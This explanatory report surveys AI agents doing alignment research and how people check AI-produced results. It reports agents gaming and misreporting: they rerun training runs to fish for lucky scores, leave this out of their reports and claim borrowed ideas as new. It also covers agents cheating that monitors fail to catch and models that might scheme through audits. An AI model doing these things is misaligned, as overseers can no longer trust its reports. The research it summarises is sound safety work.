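Some independent evidence suggests that cheating is hard to locate in long records. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, collected 169 transcripts in which a research agent had cheated. The researchers had inserted the cheating in 128 of them, so they knew exactly where it was. A typical transcript had 264 commands, only one of them dishonest. The best AI monitor tested, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.9 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many dishonest commands a monitor finds with how many of its accusations are correct.

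The August monitor only had to notice that something in a transcript was wrong, which is easier than finding the exact command, so the Meta result does not give an error rate for that monitor. Li and colleagues also based one of their 13 tasks on the environment Anthropic released in April, but they used it to collect examples of cheating and did not try to reproduce the PGR of 0.97.

### A weaker Claude aligns a stronger one

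In most of these experiments a powerful model improved a much weaker one, but iterated alignment needs weaker models to improve stronger ones. In an early test of this, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix alignment failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable. Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158 on an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI.

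The early version had received some initial training on examples relevant to alignment, but not most of the training Anthropic normally gives a model before release. Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten failures together. The researchers rejected any attempt that made one of the failures significantly worse, made the model refuse harmless requests, or made it recognise more often that it was being tested. To keep each trial cheap, Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not change the training method.

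In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the safety gap on the Petri audit, while the released Opus 4.8, with its full alignment training, closed 72%. The best solution used a dataset of about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public data. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. But that procedure must also address many failures that the audit did not measure, so the two datasets had different purposes.

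In the main experiments, agents improved public benchmark scores, and Petri provided a separate check on their methods. In this experiment, Sonnet 5 tried to raise the Petri score directly, so the 65% partly reflects how well it learned to satisfy that audit. It is also the best result from more than 50 attempts. The researchers did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could bring back old failures or create new ones.

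Sonnet 5 did some of the work that Agent N would do on Agent N+1 in the plan for iterated alignment. It is encouraging that a slightly weaker model found useful training data for a stronger one so quickly. But the experiment did not include the overall safety assessment. Nobody asked Sonnet 5 to establish that the new model was not scheming, and a scheming model could have scored well if it recognised the audit without showing it.

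### The work left to people

In both studies people did little of the searching, but they set up the problem and decided what the results meant.

| Human task | Weak-to-strong study, April | Alignment failures study, August |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing measures | Chose the problem, the models and the score, and built three datasets | Chose ten failures and the benchmarks for each |
| Closing loopholes | Balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, and repaired the environment after cheating | Hid the test data, banned copying from stronger models and set limits on lost abilities |
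| Judging meaning | Decided which shortcuts defeated the purpose, and looked for reasons why the production test showed no clear gain | Decided how far to trust the comparison with people, and which failures the benchmarks left out |

Before accepting a benchmark in the August study, the researchers read about 25 of its examples and 25 answers from a model to check that the labels were right and that the test provoked the intended behaviour. Each failure had four to six benchmarks, including the hidden one, so this comes to between 2,000 and 3,000 items in total.

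### Whether designing evaluations is the new bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. The August study supports this for failures that already have benchmarks. When a team of agents worked with only one benchmark for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page hijack a model, its method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On two benchmarks the team had not seen, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. A better set of tests made more difference here than a better search would have.

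The methods that agents developed with several benchmarks showed a similar pattern. Audits of a few methods from different parts of the ranking gave the following results, on a scale where 10 is the most harmful behaviour.

| Failure | Untrained model | Method near the middle of the ranking | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

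Agents that moved from the middle to the top of the ranking barely improved on the audit. There may have been nothing more to learn from the benchmarks by then, although Chen and colleagues note that the small models may have reached their limit instead. The researchers tested too few methods to tell which explanation is right.

An evaluation also has to penalise easy ways of looking safe. In a week-long search on a larger open model, the best acceptable attempt scored 21.6. Another scored 48.0 but was rejected because it made the model refuse more harmless requests. Of the 73 rejected attempts, 69 had this fault. The researchers had added a check for it beforehand. Without that check, the search would have selected a less useful model, and the measured progress would have been more than twice as large.

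If agents could design good evaluations themselves, the bottleneck would not last. Li and colleagues tested this by having a Meta model, Muse Spark 1.1, build benchmarks for AI research agents. Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 out of 100 on what Muse Spark built alone, which left almost no room to measure improvement. With a one-sentence instruction from a person, Muse Spark built a benchmark on whether an author's reply answers a reviewer's criticism, and Claude scored 83.1. When Muse Spark had detailed instructions and a list of source material, Claude's score fell to 65.9.

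In another test, the agent stopped making progress until a person gave it three pieces of advice. One was to test agents on tasks that took several hours. Muse Spark itself scored 64.2 on the resulting harder benchmark, compared with 88.1 on the one it made when it continued without advice.

These experiments are small. The unaided result comes from a single run in which the agent also chose its own topic. A hard benchmark is also not necessarily a good one. AI reviewers did part of the quality control and found, for instance, that some tasks contained their own answers. Li and colleagues expect agents to need less help as models improve, but say that nobody yet knows how to delegate the choice of which problems are worth making difficult.

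Africa had made a related prediction in March 2026, that senior researchers with good judgement would become more valuable as the cost of carrying out research fell. The prediction is about choosing what to measure, which people did in both Anthropic studies. The August finding that experienced researchers' ideas did not help the agents does not contradict it, because those researchers were choosing a method after someone else had fixed the measures.

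The claim that the bottleneck is moving to evaluations is much weaker as a description of alignment research in general. Both studies used problems that already had a score, so it is not surprising that ideas for solving them became easy to generate. To assess Agent N+1, a developer would need an evaluation that distinguishes an agent with good intentions from one that is pretending. Designing that evaluation is very close to the core work that critics say delegation postpones, so if the bottleneck really is moving to evaluations, much of that work moves there too.

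Chen and colleagues recognise that the agents cannot work on failures too new or too rare to have a benchmark. They suggest training a model to predict the failures of each new generation from those of earlier ones. They also expect slower progress on failures that only appear when an agent works for days. A search of 150 half-hour training runs takes about three days of processor time. If each trial took three days, the same search would take 450 days.

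### Methods that people may not understand

The agents' ideas sometimes surprised Wen and colleagues, who had expected several of the successful directions to fail. They describe some of the ideas as "alien", though even these can be explained. In their example, the method keeps only the training labels that fit how the strong model already groups similar examples. They found it much quicker to understand and verify such methods than to think of them. This supports the view that checking research is easier than doing it when the problem has a clear score.

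They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results. An agent might then find a method that works on every available test for reasons nobody can explain. People could still use the method, but they would have trouble predicting when it would stop working, which matters most when the next model differs from the ones they tested.

The August methods were mostly conventional. In two extra runs, the researchers accepted only ideas that an AI judge considered novel. On the Petri audit, the resulting method did much better than the usual one on power seeking but worse on flattery, where it barely improved on the untrained model. Methods became more complicated as each search went on, but among methods from the same stage, the more complicated ones had little or no advantage. A developer could perhaps insist on simpler methods without losing much.

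To keep the work readable, Chen and colleagues made agents write a short paper on each method before seeing its results, so that the agents could not invent a justification afterwards. One person reading each of the 1,601 papers for 20 minutes would need more than 13 working weeks, so people would have to rely on scores or AI reviewers to decide which to read.

Wen and colleagues suggest training agents to make their work easier to understand. If people judged the explanations, this would be another form of training on human approval, with the same weakness. In the August study, an AI monitor compared each paper with its code and rejected papers that described the code inaccurately or left out important details. This check can catch a false description of what a method does, but not a mistaken explanation of why it works.

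## Tests of research judgement and open-ended research

Both Anthropic studies gave the agents a score to raise. Much alignment research has no such score, so researchers have to decide which questions matter, which experiments would answer them and when a result is convincing. In 2026, several groups tried to measure how well AI systems make these judgements.

### Choosing between two proposals

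In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. They started with 93 proposals that people had written for an Anthropic fellowship, and had Claude Opus 4.6 infer questions that could have prompted them. One question was what research would help when defences against prompt injection do well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks. Opus 4.6 then wrote three new proposals for each of 45 questions, 135 in all.

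Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them read the proposals individually, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept two proposals as a test item only if one researcher had scored them at least two points apart and felt strongly confident after the discussion. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

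Baig and colleagues estimate that researchers from outside the discussion would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time. The figure is rough because often no other researcher had read both proposals, so they had to combine scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had read both, agreement was 83%.

The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. The others did no better than guessing. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, and if all 19 models were guessing independently, there would be a 40 to 50% chance that at least one reached 60%. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is better evidence that it has some judgement. Longer reasoning improved its accuracy by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time, and no other model improved in both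 formats.

Part of the models' trouble, which may be easy to correct, was that they favoured whichever proposal better answered the original question, despite instructions not to focus on that. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions but, judging from its overall score, on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models did 17 percentage points better on those 18 pairs. Reversing the order of the proposals could also shift the models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 points.

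General ability does not seem to be enough for this kind of judgement. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Critics of the test object that neither side had enough time or help. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including time to discuss it with one another. Each model worked alone, and Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. A safer, narrower conclusion is that a model working briefly and alone agrees with researchers less often than researchers agree with one another after a discussion.

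### Experts who disagree

Before any discussion, two researchers who scored the same proposals preferred the same one 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. The table shows how agreement with researchers outside the discussion varied with confidence.

| | Weak confidence | Medium confidence | Strong confidence | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 56% | 49% | 59% | 53% |
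| After discussion | 46% | 42% | 68% | 49% |

Discussion increased researchers' agreement with outsiders only where the researchers came out of it strongly confident, which happened in 65 of 353 comparisons. In the rest, they still agreed with outsiders no more often than chance.

Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In about a third of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, both found it confusing, or one did not know of earlier work. More time would probably have resolved many of these disagreements. In another 44%, the researchers expected different things from a technique or a future AI system, or weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, and such disagreements can remain however carefully both researchers read the proposal.

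Low agreement limits what anyone can learn by comparing a model with experts. Suppose every pair has a better proposal, and each researcher picks it with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Agreement of 53% implies that each researcher is right about 62% of the time. A model that always chose the better proposal would therefore match one researcher's unfiltered choices only about 62% of the time, which is about how often Fable 5 matched the filtered ones. Agreement of 77% implies that each researcher is right about 87% of the time, so the filtered pairs distinguish good models from poor ones much more clearly. But the filtering also removed the close decisions, which are the ones a research team would most want help with.

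The formula assumes that researchers make mistakes independently. If they share a mistaken belief about which methods work, they will agree more often than their accuracy warrants, and a model that corrected the belief would score lower for it. Expert preferences are a reasonable test of whether a model has caught up with experts on fairly clear cases, but they cannot show that its judgement is good where experts are wrong.

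*TastyBench* uses citations instead of experts' preferences. It ranks 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by citations per month over their first 15 months, then tests how well models can guess the ranking. Citations come from many more people than ten raters, but they also reward popular topics and arrive too late to help anyone decide what to work on.

### Predicting experiments that researchers ran

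Another test measures whether models can propose the experiments reported in finished papers. In August 2026, researchers took four recent AI safety papers and hid every experiment except the one behind the main finding. They asked seven models to propose up to 64 follow-up experiments for each paper, and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether any proposal matched a hidden experiment. A match required the same manipulation, such as removing the same component from the training data, but the proposal did not have to predict the result.

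| Subject of the paper | Hidden experiments | GPT-5.5 found, on average | Fable 5 found, on average | All models together found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model its developer's written principles early in training | 8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 8 |
| Whether models notice words that someone else put in their replies | 12 | 8.8 | 6.0 | 10 |
| Effects of text about AI alignment in early training data | 9 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 7 |
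| Misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts | 7 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 |

Results depended more on the paper than on the model. On the last paper, all the models missed the same five experiments, which tested whether inoculation prompting, a known safety technique, would leave a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. Inoculation prompting involves explicitly requesting the bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it unasked. No model connected the technique with the paper's main finding. Even after the researchers revealed one of the inoculation experiments, the models rarely found the others.

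This could mean that models miss less obvious connections between lines of research. But the test rewards them for guessing what particular people did, and a good team could have chosen other experiments. The researchers thought several of the unmatched proposals were worthwhile. Four papers, with four runs for each setting, are also too few to rank the models.

Another safety researcher disputed the check for memorised papers, which had flagged Claude Haiku 4.5 as having memorised a paper that came out two months after the model did. The check had asked models whether they recognised each paper, and weaker models may have said yes when they didn't. The study's researchers conceded that the check was poor and tried asking for the authors' names instead, which gave no sign that any model knew the paper flagged for Haiku 4.5. The critic also doubted that memorisation had affected the results,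 and was more worried about the small samples and about whether the prompts had brought out the models' best work.

### Screening proposals before anyone runs them

A research team can also use judgement to reject bad experiments before running them. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this for machine-learning research in general. They collected submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and kept those whose reviewers largely agreed about how sound the methods were. They then extracted the hypothesis and planned experiments from each submission, leaving out the results. This gave 641 proposals from submissions rated highly for soundness and 458 from submissions rated poorly.

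With ordinary instructions, 12 models accepted 74% of the poor proposals on average. When Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong, the models accepted far fewer poor proposals but also rejected most of the good ones. The last column of the table shows how much acceptance should raise confidence in a proposal, according to the earlier rule.

| Judge | Good proposals accepted | Poor proposals accepted | Acceptance multiplies the odds by |
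|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, ordinary instructions | 91.8% | 74.0% | 1.2 |
| Average of 12 models, strict instructions | 36.2% | 19.9% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary instructions | 74.6% | 35.4% | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict instructions | 66.4% | 27.8% | 2.4 |

Strict instructions made Opus 4.6 a better judge, but they led GPT-5.4 to reject all 1,099 proposals. A developer would therefore have to test a filter on proposals of known quality before relying on it, and there may be few of those in new alignment research.

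The conference reviewers had seen the results, so some of their ratings may reflect how an experiment turned out. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. Measured against these verdicts, models given ordinary instructions still accepted about 65% of the unsound proposals. The published percentages imply that the researchers' verdicts matched the conference labels on about 80% of the proposals, compared with 56% expected by chance. Agreement was much better than in TASTE's unfiltered comparisons, perhaps because the soundness of an experiment is a narrower question than its value, and because Ho and colleagues had left out submissions with middling ratings.

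Models do notice gross errors. When Ho and colleagues replaced the experiments in 100 good proposals with ones that plainly did not test the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It could screen out hopeless proposals before people read them. Later models may do better than those in this study, which date from early 2026 or before, but nobody has shown that they catch subtler flaws.

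### Inventing a method

Agents might do better at research when they can run experiments and learn from the results than when they only judge proposals. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training method. The target was self-distillation policy optimisation, a recent method developed by humans in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper that introduced it. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access.

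Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, but Sol's method made training much slower, and some of the gain came from changes outside the rules. After correcting for both, Owen and Bye estimate the figure at 15%, mostly from techniques that Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents claimed more than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports also presented borrowed ideas as largely new. Someone who read only the reports would have thought the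 agents had succeeded.

The agents had problems besides poor ideas. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably had the human paper in their training data. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the paper's method, without saying where it came from. Fable 5.1 tried the method but gave it up after some discouraging experiments. Even Fable 5, when given the text of the paper, failed to match the original result. The test covers only one invention, but agents fell short on it even though it had a clear score. The agents that succeeded on measurable alignment problems were mostly recombining published techniques, while this task required improving on a strong baseline.

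### Answering a research question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents a task with no score to improve. Researchers at Princeton and elsewhere found two teams whose papers were under review and not yet public, so an agent could not look up their answers. They gave an agent each paper's central question and asked it to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The teams then graded the results, which they were unusually well placed to do after spending months on the same questions.

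Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for experiments and full internet access. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed research directions much like the human teams' own. But they tested these ideas on small datasets that they had made or picked by hand, then presented weak negative results as substantial findings. The human teams rated the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

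The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and none of the reviews recommended acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the objections that the human teams later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats rather than redesigning the experiments. Both agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed course afterwards, although they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

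The human teams knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample. To test whether the software around the model caused the failures, the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and nearly all of them recurred.

More recent models have not taken this test, but they still fall short on a broader range of research work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own jobs, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about two-thirds of the standards Epoch AI sets for human work. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard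 for an employee.

### Many attempts in place of good judgement

Leike responds to results like these by arguing that judgement takes little of his colleagues' time, and that models could make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas. The second argument is stronger than the first, which is weak on its own because a team can choose the wrong project in an afternoon and spend six months on it.

Experiments on scored problems support him. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models choose experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI development. The model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing power as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run by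 the model cost about a thirtieth as much as one by a human expert.

By this measure, the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have improved more steadily, doubling about every 14.6 months with no recent acceleration. Both trends are evidence against the idea that models simply lack judgement. But the test covers only part of research judgement, which Sherburn divides into choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting them. Sherburn gave the models the problem, and they could see from the score whether an experiment had helped.

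Critics reply that where no score exists, trying many ideas only works if someone can pick out the good ones. The study with hidden experiments gives some sense of the difficulty. GPT-5.5 found 6.7 of the 36 hidden experiments on average when it made four proposals per paper, and 21 when it made 64. It found about three times as many of the experiments that people had thought worth running, but the list to choose from was sixteen times as long.

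Suppose a developer chooses among 64 proposals in a knockout, comparing them in pairs and keeping the winner each time. The best proposal has to win six comparisons. If the judge is right 60% of the time, like Fable 5 in TASTE, the best proposal wins the knockout about 5% of the time (0.6⁶). At the researchers' 77% accuracy, this rises to about 21%, while a random draw would pick it 1.6% of the time. The winner could still be a good proposal without being the best, and several independent judges would do better than one. But more proposals require more rounds, and each round gives the judge another chance to reject the best one.

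The developer could instead run every proposal and judge the results. A hundred projects like those the two human teams graded would cost $300,000, at $3,000 of model use each, which a large AI company could easily afford. But the company would also have to grade a hundred papers, and each one took experts days. The agents in Epoch AI's test showed why the company could not rely on the papers' own conclusions.

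AI reviewers might do some of that grading. They rejected every draft in the two open-ended projects, and the human teams agreed, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. Nobody has tested whether these reviewers would recognise a good paper written by an agent.

Leike's approach could succeed if judgement learned on problems with a score carries over to problems without one. The evidence so far is mixed at best. Opus 5.5 chose experiments better than experts when a score could correct it, but several of the strongest models could not predict which proposals safety researchers would prefer. For many questions, a later experiment can show which choice was right, but a developer deciding whether Agent N+1 is scheming can't safely run such an experiment. The filter would then have to rely on the judgement that the extra attempts were meant to replace.

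## What it costs to check AI-produced research in other fields

AI systems already produce a great deal of research in mathematics, physics and cryptography, and people in those fields have had to decide how much of it to believe. Checking it has sometimes taken almost no effort, but in other cases it has become the main limit on what they can use.

### The speed limit

When checking a result takes a tenth of the labour of producing it by hand, output can rise at most tenfold, and only if people do nothing but check. If they also still do a fraction *f* of the work behind each result, and checking takes a fraction *c*, output per researcher can rise by a factor of at most

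1 ÷ (*f* + *c*).

With *c* at 0.1, cutting people's share of the work from 10% to 1% raises the limit from 5 to about 9.

This formula assumes that every checked result is useful. If only a share *s* of the results is sound, people have to check 1/*s* results on average to find one they can use. Even if they do no other work and never make a mistake, the limit falls to *s* ÷ *c*. When *c* is 0.1, output can reach at most 2.5 times what people would produce by hand if a quarter of the results are sound, and there is no gain if only a tenth are.

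*c* depends on how much the reviewer has to verify. By Leike's figures for conference peer review, output could rise at least eighty-fold. But conference reviewers mostly judge a paper as written and seldom rerun its experiments. One reviewer would need 40 working weeks to spend an hour on each of the 1,601 methods from Anthropic's August experiments, instead of 20 minutes reading about it.

### Proofs that a computer can check

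In mathematics, a computer can now do most of the checking, which used to be slow. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify, according to Anthropic. With a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. If any step fails, the program rejects the proof, so reviewers don't have to spend time finding an AI system's false steps.

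Computer-checked proofs have let mathematicians accept AI results much faster than they could have read them. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis together with Claude. *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), a Chinese article in Huxiu on AI in mathematics and physics, reports that independent researchers and Lean users confirmed the proof. Critics called its publication hasty and the manuscript hard to follow, but they could know the theorem was true without following it. OpenAI also released more than 700 AI-written mathematics papers in one day that October, which would take a single referee about 14 years to review at one week per paper.

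Programmers can use the same tools. They write a formal specification of what their code should do, then prove that the code always meets it, even in cases nobody thought to test (Kleppmann 2025, *Prediction*). Writing the proof was difficult because it took so much labour. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying the 8,700 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Reading that proof at 100 lines an hour would take a person a working year, but the checker makes that unnecessary.

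AI systems can now do much of the proof-writing too. Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, describes this in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* as automating the hardest and slowest parts of verification. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, after repairing bugs in some of them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* compares this with the 20 person-years it took to verify seL4.

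The two efforts proved different kinds of things, though. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires. One of the new proofs, about a library for RISC-V chips, shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That guarantee is useful, but anyone who relies on it has to notice all of those conditions.

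### What a proof leaves for people to check

A proof checker guarantees that the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms, but not that the statement expresses what people meant. Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts lists but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a checker will accept a proof that it does. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

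Mathematicians have to read formal statements just as carefully. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem shows that a fluid can reach infinite speed under a smooth outside force. The case with no outside force needs a separate theorem, which other researchers proved in November, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. Both theorems could be summarized as "Navier–Stokes blows up", so that summary doesn't show which one a checker confirmed.

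The guarantee also extends only to what the proof covers. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes feeding large numbers of unusual inputs to a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression program. This exposed a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its memory. The fault was in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that the verified program needs to run.

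A checker also cannot determine how important a theorem is. Huxiu reports that OpenAI described one of its results as solving half of the existence problem for Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles. Critics accused the company of exaggerating the result's importance, and confirming the mathematics again would not answer that complaint.

Checking a short theorem may take people an afternoon, but it can take much longer when they have to decide what to do about the theorem.

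### A checked proof that still needed a panel

On 16 November 2026, Anthropic shared several new results on lattice cryptography with a group of cryptographers. Lattice methods are meant to protect data from quantum computers, and two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are US standards. Ryan (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that major web browsers, Signal and iMessage already use ML-KEM. An internal Claude model had found the main result, a quantum algorithm that attacks the family of problems behind these standards. The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the proof assistant Lean had checked the proofs.

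The cryptographers could therefore trust the mathematics, but they still had to work out whether anyone's data was at risk. Their answer came two weeks later, on 30 November, in the *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The group concluded that the attack does not break the standards and advised organisations to continue adopting them.

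The theorem describes how the cost of an attack grows as the underlying mathematical objects get larger. These objects consist of *k* components, each of size *n*. For a fixed *k*, the cost grows roughly as

*n*^(*C* log *n*),

where *C* is a constant. If *n* doubles from 256 to 512, its base-2 logarithm rises from 8 to 9, so the exponent of the cost, written as a power of two, rises by about a quarter (from 64*C* to 81*C*). With an attack whose cost grows exponentially in *n*, that exponent would double. Larger keys of this kind would therefore add much less security than cryptographers had believed.

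The growth rate alone does not show whether an attack is practical. CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest standard keys, vastly more than previously known attacks need. The standards also raise security by increasing *k* while keeping *n* at 256, so they don't rely on the kind of growth that the theorem weakens. But the panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon, and it could not tell whether improvements would ever threaten real systems.

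The panel used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how much computation it would need. This was reasonable because the attack would still have been hopeless if the estimate had been too high by a factor of about 2^80, or a trillion trillion. A reviewer can rely on a rough estimate when even a very large error would not change the decision.

Ryan expected the full consequences for standards to take "weeks or months to sort out, not days". NIST, the agency responsible for the standards, said in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. The statement came 17 days after Anthropic first shared the results, which is quick for a standards body. But NIST would soon fall behind if an AI system produced such a result every few days.

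Some attacks are easier to judge because people can try them. In July, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Claude had developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it cuts the estimated work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, or about 275 billion. Anyone can test this on a newly generated key. For the two larger versions, the estimates fell to 2^108 and 2^182 steps, which are still too many to carry out, so people again have to rely on analysis. As of that report, nobody had announced whether HAWK's designers or NIST would change anything in response.

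### More papers than moderators can handle

Most research doesn't come with a proof that a computer can check. arXiv, the main site where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before publication, relies on volunteer moderators to screen them. The moderators only decide whether each paper is suitable for the site and don't referee it, but even this light check has become a bottleneck.

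Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, then two years to double again. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets. At an invented ten minutes per ticket, they would take 1,500 hours to handle, enough work for about nine full-time staff that month.

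On 1 October, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. Boboris explains that before AI tools, there was a practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators only had to deal with the few people who far exceeded it. She calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record each month now depends on "human bandwidth" rather than on how much science people are doing. She accepts that the volunteers are under great pressure, because submissions on AI alone grew more than sixfold in two years. But she points out that researchers with AI tools can now move from one question to the next in days, and that people still choose the questions and judge the results.

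A cap of this kind also doesn't improve the average paper, since it can delay someone with three good papers without affecting someone with two bad ones. And because it limits only the number of papers per author, the total can keep growing. Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) that arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October, another record. A developer that limited how many results each of its agents could submit would have much the same problem, unless it also limited the number of agents.

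### When the answer key is wrong

Physicists have a further difficulty with checking, because an AI system may be more accurate than the people who mark its work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists across theoretical physics. A world expert would typically need up to a day for each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, attempted all 50 for $116.

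*I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that Astra at first appeared to get nearly 90% right. The organisers showed Astra the human solutions and asked it to find its mistakes. Astra replied that the mistakes were in the human solutions. The specialists rechecked their work and found subtle errors, and each corrected answer matched Astra's. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

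Only one of the five or six answers that the organisers first marked wrong was actually wrong. This is to be expected when the solver is better than the marker. If the specialists had made errors on 10% of the problems and Astra on 2%, and their errors were independent, more than four-fifths of the disagreements would be due to the specialists' errors. A reviewer who always trusted the human answer would therefore reject correct work in most of these disagreements, but a reviewer who always accepted Astra's answer would never catch its mistakes.

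The specialists could settle each dispute because a calculation has one right answer and they could go through it again. The organisers had reason to look only where the answers differed, so nobody would have found an error that Astra and a specialist had both made.

Marking took little effort in this test because the answers had already been worked out. Chandra and colleagues turned formulas into numbers so that a program could compare them with the key. But one of the researchers had needed about a day to produce a single answer, about black holes, by adapting a calculation from his own earlier paper. Without a key, a physicist might have to redo most of such a calculation to confirm the answer. Then *c* would be close to 1, and AI would save hardly any time on results that people insisted on checking this way.

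AI systems can also check people's work. Andreas Karch, a physicist who wrote one of the faulty answers, told Kagan-Kans that he now gives Astra one of his old papers each day, and that it comments on almost every one. This could make published physics more reliable, but Karch still has to decide which comments are right, and he can do only one paper a day. Suvrat Raju, who helped organise the test, does not plan a second version, because he thinks models have roughly reached the limit of the well-defined calculations that people can do.

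Some parts of physics have no known answer to check an AI's result against. Huxiu gives the example of quantum gravity, where observing the relevant effects would require instruments far beyond present technology. An AI system could write many consistent theories of quantum gravity, and physicists would have no experiment with which to choose between them.

### When a person in the loop catches errors

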